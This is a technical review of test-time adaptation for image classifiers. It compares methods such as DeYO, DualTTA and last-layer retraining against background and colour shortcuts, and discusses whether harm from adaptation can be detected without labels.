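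## Can checking what a prediction rests on protect those groups?

Entropy filters fail on the worst Waterbirds group because a confident prediction can rest on the background. *Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* proposed DeYO ("Destroy Your Object") in 2024 to deal with this. DeYO breaks up the shape of the object and checks whether the model's prediction changes.

### Shuffling the image

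DeYO handles each test image in four steps:

1. The model predicts a class, and DeYO skips the image if the entropy is above 0.5 ln C, where C is the number of classes.
2. DeYO cuts the image into a 4×4 grid and shuffles the 16 patches. Colours and textures survive within each patch, but the object's outline does not.
3. The model classifies the shuffled image x′. DeYO measures how far the probability of the originally predicted class ŷ has dropped:

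$$d = p_{\hat y}(x) - p_{\hat y}(x')$$

4. DeYO skips the image if d is below a threshold. Otherwise it lowers the entropy of the prediction for the original image, with a weight of exp(E₀ − H) + exp(d).

E₀ is usually 0.4 ln C. The threshold for d is 0.2 or 0.3 on ImageNet-C and 0.5 on Waterbirds and ColoredMNIST. With two classes, a drop of more than 0.5 means shuffling changed the model's answer.

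An invented example with two photographs of waterbirds on land shows how the check works:

| | Photograph A | Photograph B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted class | Waterbird (right) | Landbird (wrong) |
| Probability of that class | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Entropy | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Probability of that class after shuffling | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| Drop | 0.79 | 0.02 |
| DeYO's decision | Accept | Reject |

Both photographs pass the entropy limit of 0.35. An entropy-based weight would favour B, with 1.15 against 1.05 for A, because the model is more confident about B. DeYO gives A a weight of 3.3 and rejects B because the patches of forest alone are enough to produce the same answer.

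The two-feature bird model from the previous section shows how such a choice affects the weights. Suppose the shape has a weight of 5 and the background a weight of 2, and that shuffling removes the shape completely. For a waterbird on land, shuffling changes the logit from 3 to −2, so the answer flips and the image passes. The update then raises the shape weight by 0.14 and lowers the background weight by 0.14. For a waterbird on water, the logit falls from 7 to 2, so the answer stays the same and DeYO rejects the image. Images pass only when shape and background disagree and the shape determines the answer, so every accepted update weakens the background shortcut.

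With the weights reversed, the model relies on the background for every image, so no image passes DeYO's check. DeYO then does not update the weights, which avoids harm but does not correct the model. It can only help a model that already relies on the shape for some of the images where shape and background conflict.

### What DeYO gains

On Waterbirds, DeYO raised worst-group accuracy from the source model's 64.90% to 73.92%, and average accuracy from 83.16% to 87.42%. On ColoredMNIST, it raised worst-group accuracy from 20.05% to 67.39% and average accuracy from 63.40% to 78.24%. On the ordinary corruptions of ImageNet-C at severity 5, it reached 48.6% accuracy, compared with 43.1% for Tent and 47.8% for EATA. Nguyen Phuong and colleagues reran DeYO and measured slightly lower worst-group accuracies of 71.98% on Waterbirds and 65.59% on ColoredMNIST.

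The shuffling check accounts for most of the gain on Waterbirds. Adding only an entropy filter to Tent left worst-group accuracy at about 55%, while adding only the shuffling filter raised it to 66.6%. Full DeYO reached 73.1% in this series of runs, and removing its entropy filter raised that to 76.0%. On ImageNet-C, the shuffling check added only about 1.2 points to the 47.4% reached with entropy filtering and weighting alone.

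*Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* also compared how well entropy and the drop rank images in the worst Waterbirds group. It sorted the images from most to least trustworthy by each measure, then averaged the error rate as it included more of them. A random order should score about 35%, the source model's error rate on the whole group. Entropy scored 56.3%, apparently worse than chance, and the drop after patch shuffling scored 14.8%. The drop after covering the centre of the image was slightly better, at 13.8%, because the birds in this dataset are always in the middle.

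These gains do not establish that DeYO passes the third test of safety, which allows no group to lose accuracy. Some groups probably lost accuracy on ColoredMNIST. If the average gives each of the four groups equal weight, as Nguyen Phuong and colleagues describe for their nearly identical figures, DeYO's four accuracies total 313 points. No group is below 67.39%, so the two groups whose colour matches their class average at most 89.1%. A source model that relies on colour probably did better than that on them. It could have done worse only if it classified at least 55% of one group whose colour conflicts with its class correctly, and 20% of the other.

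DeYO's settings also differ between benchmarks. On ColoredMNIST it uses no entropy filter, and on Waterbirds it uses five times the usual learning rate because so few images pass. The exact threshold for the drop matters less. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy stayed between 71.7% and 74.8% for thresholds from 0.2 to 0.7, but fell to 58.8% at zero. DeYO took 114 seconds to process 50,000 images, compared with 86 for Tent.

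### When shape is the wrong feature

Waterbirds and ColoredMNIST suit DeYO because shape identifies the class in each, and the shortcut is a background or colour that survives shuffling. In other tasks, shape is the shortcut, and a feature that survives shuffling identifies the class.

CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, is a common test for shortcuts. The task is to tell blond hair from other hair colours, and the shortcut is the person's sex, since blond men make up only 1% of the training images. Shuffling an image doesn't change the hair colour, so a correct prediction based on it may barely change, and DeYO would reject the image. A prediction based on face shape could change a lot, and DeYO would then keep the image. In that case, DeYO would strengthen the shortcut. There seems to be no published test of DeYO on CelebA.

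In *Beyond Invariance*, Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022) describe a medical task with the same problem. The task is to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, and the patient's sex is a possible shortcut. A simple classifier recognized sex more reliably than the fluid (ROC-AUC 0.973 versus 0.861). They point out that breasts are often visible in the frontal scans and are easier to see than the fluid. A model that used breasts as a shortcut would be relying on a shape.

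DeYO can also discard useful images when texture or a small detail identifies the class. *Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* acknowledges that a correct prediction based on a local feature can stay the same after shuffling, which makes it look unreliable. Nguyen Phuong and colleagues suspect that this limits DeYO on Office-Home, which shows everyday objects in four visual styles. DeYO scored 59.08% there, about the same as the source model's 59.14%, while Tent reached 61.08%. On PACS, a similar dataset, DeYO scored 75.16%, slightly above Tent's 74.96%.

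Relying more on shape does not reliably protect against corruption either. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* compares ResNet-50s on images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. A model trained on ordinary photographs classified these images by shape 21.4% of the time, and one trained on heavily stylized versions of those photographs did so 81.4% of the time. Yet the second model was slightly less accurate on ImageNet-C (38.1% versus 39.8%).

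### Similar entropy, different accuracy

DeYO's averages hide large differences between runs. On ImageNet-C fog, with images in class order and a group-normalized ResNet-50, it averaged 39.7% with a spread of 27.4 points, while the source model scored 33.6%. Two runs at about 59% and one at about 1% would produce almost exactly these figures, so DeYO probably still collapses in some runs. With one image per batch, its accuracy on fog was 20.7% with a spread of 26.8 points. That variation doesn't show in the average over all 15 corruptions, which had a spread of only 1.2 points in the same setting.

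The ViT-B/16 was unstable on other corruptions. With images in class order, DeYO's accuracy varied by 25.2 points on shot noise and 18.7 on zoom blur, but by only 0.2 on fog. Even if an earlier run on the same corruption was stable, or another model did well on it, an operator cannot assume that a new run will be stable.

The final entropy doesn't identify the bad runs. Among the five zoom-blur runs that Shamsi and colleagues reported in July 2026, the one with the lowest entropy, 0.241, was only 34.6% accurate. The best run was 45.1% accurate with an entropy of 0.247, so choosing by entropy would have given an accuracy 10.5 points lower. The distance that the weights moved from the source model didn't identify the bad runs either, since it was between 0.88 and 0.95 in all five.

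As a remedy, Shamsi and colleagues adapt several copies of the scales and shifts at once and average the predictions. A penalty keeps the copies from becoming too similar. The most effective version of the penalty discourages the copies from responding to the same changes in the input. With one image per batch, adapting several copies raised a ViT's average accuracy 2.23 points above DeYO's.

Averaging the copies should reduce the effect of an unlucky run, but it protects less against a shortcut that they all inherit from the source model. Each copy also adds computation.

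### Raising entropy on likely mistakes

DeYO skips images that fail its check. DualTTA, which Nguyen Phuong and colleagues proposed in *Dual Strategies*, instead uses some of them to make the model less confident. DualTTA compares the model's prediction for the original image with its predictions for two altered versions.

One version has shuffled patches, as in DeYO. The other changes the style of the image and is meant to leave its content alone. DualTTA makes this change inside the network by randomly shifting the mean and spread of each feature in an early layer, which alters things like colour and contrast. It then measures how far the probability of the predicted class drops in each case:

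| Drop after shuffling | Drop after style change | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.4 | Below 0.7 | Likely right: lower the entropy |
| Below 0.4 | Above 0.7 | Likely wrong: raise the entropy, at half strength |
| Any other combination | | Skip |

In the earlier example, photograph B still had a landbird probability of 0.95 after shuffling. If changing the photograph's style lowered that probability from its original 0.97 to 0.20, DualTTA would raise the prediction's entropy.

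Raising entropy moves the weights in the opposite direction from lowering it. The two-feature model that relies mainly on the background has a shape weight of 2 and a background weight of 5. On a misclassified waterbird on land, Tent's update would lower the shape weight by 0.14 and raise the background weight by the same amount. DualTTA's update, before any weighting for confidence, would raise the shape weight by 0.07 and lower the background weight by the same amount. DualTTA could therefore begin to correct a model for which DeYO finds no suitable images.

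This works only if the style change disturbs the shortcut. A digit's colour is part of its style, so the method should suit ColoredMNIST. But a forest may still be recognizable after its colours and contrast change, and DualTTA then skips the image. The method also assumes that style never defines the class, so classes defined by hair colour would be a problem here too.

| Method, in the same comparison | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | ColoredMNIST, average | ColoredMNIST, worst group |
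|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 81.81% | 62.90% | 63.46% | 20.14% |
| DeYO | 87.17% | 71.98% | 77.98% | 65.59% |
| DualTTA | 88.44% | 72.53% | 82.12% | 68.82% |

DualTTA's lead of 0.55 points on the worst Waterbirds group is smaller than the differences between DeYO's own published runs. Its lead on ColoredMNIST is clearer, but most of it comes from better selection of images, since average accuracy was still 80.65% without the entropy-raising step.

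DualTTA makes many errors when it selects images. On 50,000 images with impulse noise, the model was right on 71% of the images that DualTTA treated as likely right, and wrong on 82% of those it treated as likely wrong. The model's predictions on the other 18% of the latter group were correct, but DualTTA made them less confident.

DualTTA also fails the second test of safety, which covers individual corruptions. On the group-normalized ResNet-50, it lowered accuracy on zoom blur, snow, frost and fog, with accuracy on frost falling from 46.97% to 25.75%. It raised average accuracy on ImageNet-C from 31.44% to 41.83%, but EATA reached 45.38% in the same comparison. Nguyen Phuong and colleagues repeated each experiment three times with the same random seed, so the results provide little evidence about whether DualTTA, like DeYO, is sensitive to the seed.

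### A different measure of entropy

Another way to improve DeYO is to replace its measure of entropy. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Debiasing Tsallis Entropy for Test-Time Adaptation*, start from CLIP, which they found to be overconfident on some classes and underconfident on others. They use Tsallis entropy, a generalization with an extra parameter q:

$$H_q = \frac{1}{1-q}\left(\sum_c p_c^{\,q} - 1\right)$$

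As q approaches 1, this becomes ordinary entropy. A smaller q gives low probabilities more weight. For example, the prediction (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) has an ordinary entropy of 0.64, so it looks more certain than (0.5, 0.5, 0), which has 0.69. At q = 0.5, the values are 1.05 and 0.83, so the order reverses. The measure then favours predictions that rule out some classes, even if the probability is split between the rest.

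The adaptive version, ADTE, gives each class its own q between 0.01 and 0.9. It uses a few stored recent predictions for each class to estimate how strongly the model favours that class, and gives more favoured classes a smaller q. In its main use with CLIP, ADTE updates no weights. It makes 64 altered copies of an image, keeps the 10% with the lowest entropy and averages their predictions. Accuracy over ImageNet and four variants was 67.5%, compared with 66.2% for a similar method using ordinary entropy and 61.5% for CLIP alone.

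The evidence on shortcuts comes from one experiment. Wu and colleagues replaced the entropy in DeYO with ADTE and tested the modified method on ColoredMNIST. Worst-group accuracy rose from 67.39% to 69.65% and average accuracy from 78.24% to 79.29%, with almost no extra computation. They don't report how much the results varied between runs for this test.

ADTE's design does not easily explain the gain. The method corrects a model's bias toward certain classes, but a colour shortcut can cause errors in both directions without making the model predict either class too often. Wu and colleagues expect less benefit when a model has little prediction bias.

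The formula also behaves oddly with two classes. ADTE rescales the estimated biases so that the smallest and largest always map to the ends of the range. One class therefore gets q = 0.01 and the other 0.9, however small the difference between them. The entropy that ADTE uses is

$$H = \sum_c \frac{p_c^{\,q_c}}{1-q_c}$$

A completely certain prediction then has an entropy of 1.0 for the first class and 10 for the second. Minimizing this entropy directly would push predictions towards the first class whatever the image showed. The ColoredMNIST result probably depends on another choice in how DeYO uses the measure.

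### Estimating how the groups have shifted

All the methods above guess which predictions are trustworthy. If the training images carry labels for the shortcut as well as the class, a system can handle the shortcut directly. Sun and colleagues train a model to predict both, so on Waterbirds it outputs a probability for each of the four groups. At test time, they estimate how common each group has become and adjust the probabilities:

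$$p_{\text{test}}(g \mid x) \propto p_{\text{train}}(g \mid x)\,\frac{\pi_{\text{test}}(g)}{\pi_{\text{train}}(g)}$$

Here π(g) is the share of images in group g. The test shares are unknown, so the method starts from the training shares, adjusts the probabilities for all the test images, averages those probabilities to get new shares, and repeats until the shares stop changing. It never changes the model's weights.

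The table applies the adjustment to an invented prediction for a waterbird on land, using the approximate shares in the real dataset:

| Group | Share in training | Share at test | Model's probability | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 73% | 39% | 0.80 | 0.19 |
| Landbird on water | 3.8% | 39% | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Waterbird on land | 1.2% | 11% | 0.18 | 0.76 |
| Waterbird on water | 22% | 11% | 0.01 | 0.00 |

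The model originally gave waterbirds a total probability of 0.19. Waterbirds on land are about nine times as common in the test data as in the training data, so the adjustment raises the total to 0.76 and corrects the answer.

On Waterbirds, this raised average accuracy from 93.19% with ordinary training to 95.23%. Sun and colleagues also report a worst-group accuracy of 88.38%, compared with 85.78%, but for a version that treats all groups as equally common instead of estimating their shares of the test data. The full adjustment is meant to improve average accuracy. If nearly all the test birds appeared on matching backgrounds, it would rely more on the background, which could reduce accuracy on the few that did not.

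The method needs shortcut labels for the training images, though it still worked well in a preliminary experiment with 90% of them missing. It also needs a batch of unlabelled test images and well-calibrated probabilities, which Sun and colleagues obtain using labelled validation images. They used batches of 64 or 512 test images on ColoredMNIST, and the larger batches gave better results.

The method's main assumption is that images within each group look the same as in training. This assumption lets the method distinguish a real change in frequency from a biased model, which is impossible from predicted classes alone. Fog breaks the assumption because a waterbird on land no longer looks as it did in the training images. Sun and colleagues say their method is unlikely to help with such shifts.

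### Retraining the last layer before deployment

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* instead fixes the model before anyone uses it. The idea is that an ordinary model has already learned to recognize the birds but gives the background too much weight in its last layer. In one experiment, a model's worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on normal Waterbirds images and 93.7% when the birds appeared on a plain grey background.

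The procedure keeps the trained network but replaces its last layer. It takes held-out images with known classes and groups, keeps every image in the smallest group, and randomly draws the same number from each other group. It then trains a new last layer on this balanced set, repeats the process with ten random draws, and averages the resulting weights.

Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, where DeYO's assumption about shape looks doubtful. The method uses group labels to identify which features to trust, so it does not rely on the assumption that shape is one of them.

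The improvement came with lower accuracy on other groups. Average accuracy on Waterbirds, weighted by each group's share of the training data, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. Matching groups make up 95% of that average, so their accuracy must have fallen by about four points.

| Method | Labels needed beyond ordinary training | What must hold at test time |
|---|---|---|
| DeYO | None | Shape identifies the class, and the shortcut survives shuffling |
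| DualTTA | None | The same, and a change of style leaves the class recognizable |
| ADTE inside DeYO | None | DeYO's conditions, and recent predictions reveal the model's class bias |
| Label-shift adjustment | Shortcut labels for training images, and labelled images for calibration | Each group looks the same as in training |
| Last-layer retraining | Class and group labels for a small held-out set | The network has already learned the features that identify the class |

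Where group labels are available, last-layer retraining seems to offer better protection against a known shortcut. It scored far higher than DeYO in the worst Waterbirds group, although the source models differed, and it avoids the risk of harmful updates during use. But someone has to identify the shortcut in advance, and the held-out set must include images that contradict it.

Retraining the last layer barely improves accuracy on corrupted images. Retraining it on a mixture of ordinary and stylized photographs raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C only from 39.8% to 40.7%, averaged over all severities, whereas Tent reached 56.0% in its original evaluation. A wildlife camera facing both fog and misleading backgrounds might therefore need both a retrained last layer and some form of adaptation. Nobody seems to have published a test of that combination. Adaptation would change the features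 while the retrained layer stayed fixed, so the layer's protection could weaken.

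## Can harm be detected without labels?

Filters, rebalancing and shuffling checks all fail on some streams, so an operator needs a way to notice when adaptation has made a model worse. No method can do this reliably on every stream without labels.

### Two hospitals with identical predictions

Suppose a model classifies 1,000 tissue images from a new scanner, and adaptation changes its answer from "tumour" to "normal" on 100 of them. Two hospitals have exactly the same images, and therefore the same predictions, but biopsies give different results for those 100:

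| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Images that really show normal tissue | 80 | 20 |
| Images that really show a tumour | 20 | 80 |
| Change in accuracy from adaptation | +6 points | −6 points |

A label-free monitor uses only the images and predictions, so it must give the same result in both hospitals. The example assumes that the images are too unclear to determine the diagnosis. A clear photograph does determine its label, but someone has to look at the photograph to find that label, which amounts to labelling it.

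Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove a general version of this limit. Labelled training data and unlabelled test data are enough to determine an arbitrary classifier's test accuracy only if an assumption about the shift fixes how likely each label is for each test image. They also show that two standard assumptions can give different accuracy estimates for the same data.

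Suppose a model classifies dark tissue as tumour and light tissue as normal. In training, half the images show tumours, and the tissue is dark in 90% of tumour images and 30% of normal ones, so the model is 80% accurate. At a new hospital, the share of dark images rises from 60% to 84%. If tumour and normal tissue are each dark as often as before, tumours must now make up 90% of the images, and accuracy is 88%. If dark and light images are each as likely to show a tumour as before, accuracy is 77%. The unlabelled images fit both explanations, so they can't show whether accuracy rose or fell.

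Entropy minimization also relies on an assumption, which *WISE-ATTA* (2026) traces to the observation that many shifts mainly make a model less confident without changing the class it predicts. The fog images that the model mistook for geysers did not fit this pattern.

### When the evidence can settle the choice

*When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?* (Jhawar and Wang, 2026) applies this reasoning to the decision to adapt. In its example, two situations produce the same unlabelled data, but adaptation cuts the error from 56.25% to 25.00% in one and raises it from 21.00% to 52.75% in the other. If both situations are equally likely, any rule for choosing will be wrong at least half the time. A larger selection model would not help, because the missing information is not in its input. A reliable choice is possible only if one action is best in every situation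 that fits the evidence.

Richer evidence can sometimes rule out one of the situations. Jhawar and Wang study a classifier with a single feature, which averages +2 for one class and −2 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier puts its boundary at zero. A simple form of adaptation moves the boundary to the mean of the test data, much as batch statistics do. Two different shifts can both move that mean to 1, and their formulas give these error rates for very large batches:

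| What changed | Boundary stays at zero | Boundary moves to the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Every value rose by 1 | 8.0% | 2.3% |
| The positive class now makes up 75% of the data | 2.3% | 11.9% |

A monitor cannot distinguish these cases using only the mean, but it could using the whole distribution, because the two peaks move in the first row but only change height in the second.

Jhawar and Wang found that reordering the same CIFAR-100-C images could by itself change whether the source model, batch statistics, Tent, DeYO or ROID was best. Measurements from successive parts of the stream could reveal this change, but summaries that ignored the order could not.

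### Monitoring the error rate

*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) proposes an alarm that should sound when an adapted model's average error since the start of the stream exceeds the source model's error on ordinary images by more than a tolerance, usually 5 points. The source error comes from 1,000 labelled source images. For the test images, the alarm uses a lower bound on the error, calculated from the model's uncertainty (one minus its highest class probability).

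The monitor flags every prediction whose uncertainty is above a threshold. Some flagged predictions are correct (false flags), and some wrong predictions escape the threshold (missed errors). The error rate is therefore

$$\text{error} = \text{flagged} - \text{false flags} + \text{missed errors}$$

Unlabelled images reveal only the flagged share. The monitor replaces the false flags with their share among the labelled source images and leaves out the missed errors:

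$$\text{error} \ge \text{flagged} - \text{false flags on source images}$$

This bound is valid if the share of false flags in the test stream is no larger than the share on source images plus the share of missed errors. The next table shows three invented streams, each with 12% false flags on source images:

| | Mostly unsure when wrong | Often unsure when right | Often confident when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
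| Flagged | 45% | 45% | 20% |
| False flags | 15% | 30% | 10% |
| Missed errors | 6% | 6% | 30% |
| True error | 36% | 21% | 40% |
| Lower bound | 33% | 33% | 8% |

Suppose the source error is 20% and the alarm sounds when the bound passes 25%. The alarm correctly sounds for the model that is mostly unsure when wrong. It sounds falsely for the model that is often unsure when right, because the assumption fails there. The model that is often confident when wrong easily satisfies the assumption, but the alarm doesn't sound even though the error is 40%. The guarantee therefore limits false alarms but doesn't ensure that harm is detected.

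Tent makes a model more confident as it adapts, so a fixed threshold would flag fewer and fewer predictions. Schirmer and colleagues therefore run each adapted model on the labelled source images again and choose the new threshold that best separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

Repeated checking is another problem, because an ordinary confidence interval allows for only one look at the data. An operator who checks it after every batch will eventually get a false alarm. Schirmer and colleagues instead use confidence sequences, whose bounds hold at all times simultaneously. In their experiments, the chance of any false alarm over the whole stream was at most 20%, provided the assumption held.

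#### Alarms, collapse and delay

With severe Gaussian noise on ImageNet-C, the alarm sounded within 25 steps for all the adaptation methods Schirmer and colleagues tested, including Tent and SAR. It stayed silent on clean ImageNet images and on satellite photographs where the error rose but remained within the tolerance. When they increased the noise gradually, the label-free bound stayed close to one calculated with the true labels. Reducing the labelled source set from 1,000 images to 100 delayed the alarm little or not at all.

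They also made Tent collapse on purpose by using a very high learning rate on mild noise. The model soon put every image in one class, and the alarm sounded shortly afterwards. Although collapsed models are usually very confident, the monitor probably caught this one because its threshold was repeatedly recalibrated on labelled source images. A collapsed model gets almost all of those images wrong too, so the best threshold flags nearly everything. If so, the operator could detect this kind of collapse more directly by measuring the adapted model's accuracy on those images. The experiment does not show whether the monitor would catch a model that collapses on fog but still classifies clear images well.

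A late collapse takes longer to detect because the monitor averages the error since the start. Suppose a model has an error of 25%, the alarm level is 30%, and the error suddenly jumps to 100%. After 1,000 good batches, the average passes 30% within 72 bad ones, but after 10,000 it takes 715. Restarting the monitor regularly would shorten the delay, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that the delays may be too long where late detection is harmful, and that checking the assumption requires labels from the test stream.

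The alarm also compares the adapted model with the source model on ordinary images, whereas the four tests of safety compare them on the same test images. Under severe noise, the alarm can sound even when Tent has greatly improved accuracy. It would not sound under a slight brightening, where Tent lowered a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy by about one point. Running a second monitor on the source model would not show which model is better, because each monitor gives only a lower bound. The unadapted model under severe noise was also the only case where the monitor's assumption failed throughout.

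An operator should treat an alarm as a reason to investigate. A sensible first step is to stop updating the model and run the source model on the recent images. The operator can then label a sample of the images on which the source and adapted models disagree. If the source model is right more often, restoring its weights should help. If both models do badly, the operator will have to send images to a person or take the system offline and retrain it.

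### Estimating accuracy from changed predictions

Other methods estimate accuracy directly. Garg and colleagues set a confidence threshold on labelled source images so that the share of predictions above it equals the model's accuracy. They then estimate accuracy on the test images as the share of predictions above the same threshold. This works only if the relation between confidence and accuracy carries over to the new images. Press and colleagues tested the method on images deliberately altered to fool classifiers and found that the estimate was 99.9 points too high, close to 100% when the model got almost every image wrong.

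Press and colleagues instead look at how many predictions change during adaptation. If a model already separates the images well, entropy minimization should move few of them to another class. Their method, Weighted Flips, records the source model's predictions on 1,000 images, runs RDumb for 1,000 updates and classifies the images again. It then adds up the changes:

$$WF = \sum_i \mathbf{1}[\text{prediction } i \text{ changed}]\; c_i$$

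Here c_i is the share of images on which the source model was less confident than on image i. A changed prediction counts 0.9 if the model was initially more confident about it than about 90% of the images, and 0.1 if it was more confident about it than about only 10%. For a ResNet-50, a fitted curve converts the total x into an accuracy in per cent:

$$f(x) = 0.00036x^2 - 0.32x + 75.66$$

If 300 of the 1,000 predictions change, with an average weight of 0.4, the weights total 120 and the estimated accuracy is 42.4%. If no predictions change, the estimate is 75.7%, close to the network's accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs.

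Across 23 datasets, the estimates were wrong by 5.75 points on average, compared with 8.17 for the next best method. The largest error was 21.61 points, on ImageNet-A, which contains unusually difficult photographs. Press and colleagues fitted the curve on labelled data, using clean ImageNet images and four kinds of corruption not in the main benchmark. The curve also depends on the network. The ResNet's curve was off by 8.34 points on ImageNet-C when applied to a ViT-B/16, and refitting it reduced the error to 1.64. On CIFAR-10, where few predictions change, the error was 16.64 points even after refitting.

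The method estimates how accurate the source model was before adaptation. A high total suggests that the source model was often wrong, but a changed prediction adds to the total in the same way whether it is a correction or a new mistake. An operator could therefore use the estimate to decide whether adaptation has much room to improve accuracy, but not to check whether it did. The estimate is also off by almost 6 points on average, so it can't identify the mild corruptions on which adaptation lowers accuracy by about a point.

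### Stopping when entropy looks normal

*Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching* (Bar, Shaer and Romano, 2024) introduces POEM, a method meant to prevent unnecessary updates. POEM changes a model only as far as needed to make its entropies on test images resemble the source model's entropies on ordinary images. It needs a set of unlabelled source images to measure those source entropies.

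For each test image, POEM finds the share u of source images with lower entropy. If nothing has changed, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. POEM tests this by placing imaginary bets. It starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies the stake after each image by

$$1 + \epsilon\,(u - 0.5)$$

POEM uses earlier images to set the betting variable ε between −2 and 2. With ε = 1, an image at u = 0.9 multiplies the stake by 1.4, and one at u = 0.1 multiplies it by 0.6. On ordinary images, gains and losses cancel out on average however POEM bets, and the chance that the stake ever grows twentyfold is at most 1 in 20. A large stake is therefore strong evidence that the entropies have changed.

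The same bet determines the update. POEM calculates a target position for the image's entropy:

$$\tilde u = \tfrac{1}{2}\epsilon u^2 + \left(1-\tfrac{\epsilon}{2}\right)u$$

With ε = 1 and u = 0.9, the target is 0.855, so POEM adjusts the scales and shifts to lower the entropy slightly. With ε = 0, the target equals u and the weights stay the same. If entropies fall below their normal range, ε turns negative and POEM raises the entropies, which Tent never does.

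On ImageNet-C at severity 5, with one image per batch, POEM raised a vision transformer's accuracy from 51.65% to 67.36%, compared with 62.21% for Tent. For a group-normalized ResNet-50, POEM raised accuracy from 31.44% to 38.90%, while Tent lowered it to 25.46%. On clean ImageNet images, ε stayed near zero and the weights barely changed.

But predictions can be wrong even when their entropies are normal. In the two-feature bird model, mean entropy was the same whether the model relied mainly on the background or on the bird. A change in entropy also doesn't mean that adaptation will help. Bar and colleagues report that their test detects even the mildest brightness corruption, a condition where Tent and batch statistics both lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. They also warn that a change in class frequencies alone could trigger unnecessary adaptation.

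### Deciding case by case

Two papers from autumn 2026 study how to decide, for each scan or batch, whether to use the adapted model. In *Should This Case Be Adapted?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied models that outline organs in medical scans, resetting the model before each scan. On 230 heart scans from an unfamiliar type of scanner, adaptation changed the average overlap between predicted and true outlines by only 0.00006 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it made the outlines worse on 58.7% of the scans.

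The remedy compares the outlines before and after one update. If too much has changed, the system returns the source model's outline. The decision uses no labels, but setting its cut-offs requires a labelled set. The share of scans that got worse fell to 20.0%.

Much of that improvement comes from adapting fewer scans. The system kept the source outline for 130 of the 230 scans, so those scans could not get worse. Keeping it for 130 scans chosen at random would have cut the share that got worse to about 26%, if the remaining scans had got worse at the original rate. None of the paper's signals reliably predicted which scans would lose overlap. On prostate scans, one update raised the average overlap from 0.738 to 0.752, but the system reached only 0.739, losing nearly all of the gain.

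Zhang and colleagues use a few labels from the test stream instead. Their controller, PORTAL, compares several sets of predictions for a batch, obtains labels where they differ, and uses the set that seems most accurate. On PACS images that arrived sorted by class, a fixed method combining batch statistics with mirror images scored 22.58%, the unchanged model scored 50.88%, and PORTAL scored 51.28%. On a stream of 750,000 ImageNet-C images, a version of this selection lowered the error from 50.14% to 49.55% and improved results on all 15 corruptions.

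Small differences are hard to detect even with labels. When two options were a few points apart, 75 labels left a 24–39% chance of choosing the worse one. Old labels can also mislead. In a simulation where the relation between predictions and labels suddenly reversed, a controller that gave full weight to all its past labels collected no new ones, and accuracy fell from 72.21% to 22.54%. Giving older labels less weight brought accuracy back to 67.66%.

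### Why these checks miss groups

Suppose one group makes up 5% of a stream and loses 10 points of accuracy. If the other images are unaffected, average accuracy falls by 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 points. Even if the group's accuracy fell from 100% to 0%, the average would fall by only 5 points, which would not exceed the tolerance Schirmer and colleagues usually allow.

Monitoring each group separately would avoid this dilution, but it requires knowing which group each image belongs to. A second model might recognize the background behind a bird, but the group also depends on the bird's class, which is what the system is trying to predict. The operator could instead monitor all images with a land background together, but only about 22% of those in the Waterbirds test set show waterbirds, so a 10-point loss for waterbirds on land would appear as a loss of about 2.2 points.

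An uncertainty-based monitor would not be reliable even with perfect knowledge of the groups. In the worst Waterbirds group, the most confident predictions were the least accurate, which resembles the invented stream where the model was often confident when wrong. The monitor could therefore miss a high error there. Using DeYO's shuffling check instead of uncertainty might catch more of these mistakes, since it ranked predictions in that group much better than entropy did. Such a monitor would again depend on shape being the right feature, and there seems to be no published test of one.

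The theoretical limit applies to individual classes as well as averages. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) studies systems that answer with a short list of possible classes. It proves that, without some restriction on the shift, labelled source data and unlabelled test images cannot guarantee that useful lists contain the right answer often enough for each class.

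### What a labelled sample from each group would add

An audit with labels can measure the change in each group directly. The operator runs the source model and the adapted model on the same n images from a group and counts how many answers adaptation corrected and how many it broke. If those shares are r and w, the change in accuracy is r − w, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{r + w - (r-w)^2}{n}}$$

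Suppose adaptation corrects 4% of a group's answers and changes 14% from right to wrong, so accuracy falls from 65% to 55%. The table gives the approximate 95% margin of error around the measured change of −10 points. Its last column shows how much precision the operator would lose by testing each model on a different sample of n images.

| Labelled images from the group, n | Margin, same images for both models | Margin, different images for each model |
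|---|---|---|
| 25 | ±16 points | ±27 points |
| 100 | ±8 points | ±14 points |
| 400 | ±4 points | ±7 points |
| 1,000 | ±2.6 points | ±4.3 points |

With 25 labeled images, the operator could easily mistake a 10-point loss for chance. With 100, the confidence interval runs from about −18 to −2 points, so the operator can tell that there is harm but not how large it is. An audit needs around 130 images to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point loss. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many labels, so an audit can rule out severe harm to a group much more easily than it can rule out any harm.

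Finding the images may take more labelling than the table shows. If a group makes up 5% of the stream, finding 100 of its members by random sampling means labelling about 2,000 images. Sampling by background would reduce the work. Selecting only images that the model classifies as waterbirds would be unsafe, because it would miss the waterbirds that the model mistakes for landbirds.

The operator can label only the images where the models disagree, since the others don't affect the difference in accuracy. In the example, the models disagree on 18% of the group, so labeling about 18 of every 100 images measures the change as well as labeling all 100. The operator would still need an estimate of the group's size to turn the counts into percentages, and would not learn how accurate either model is overall.

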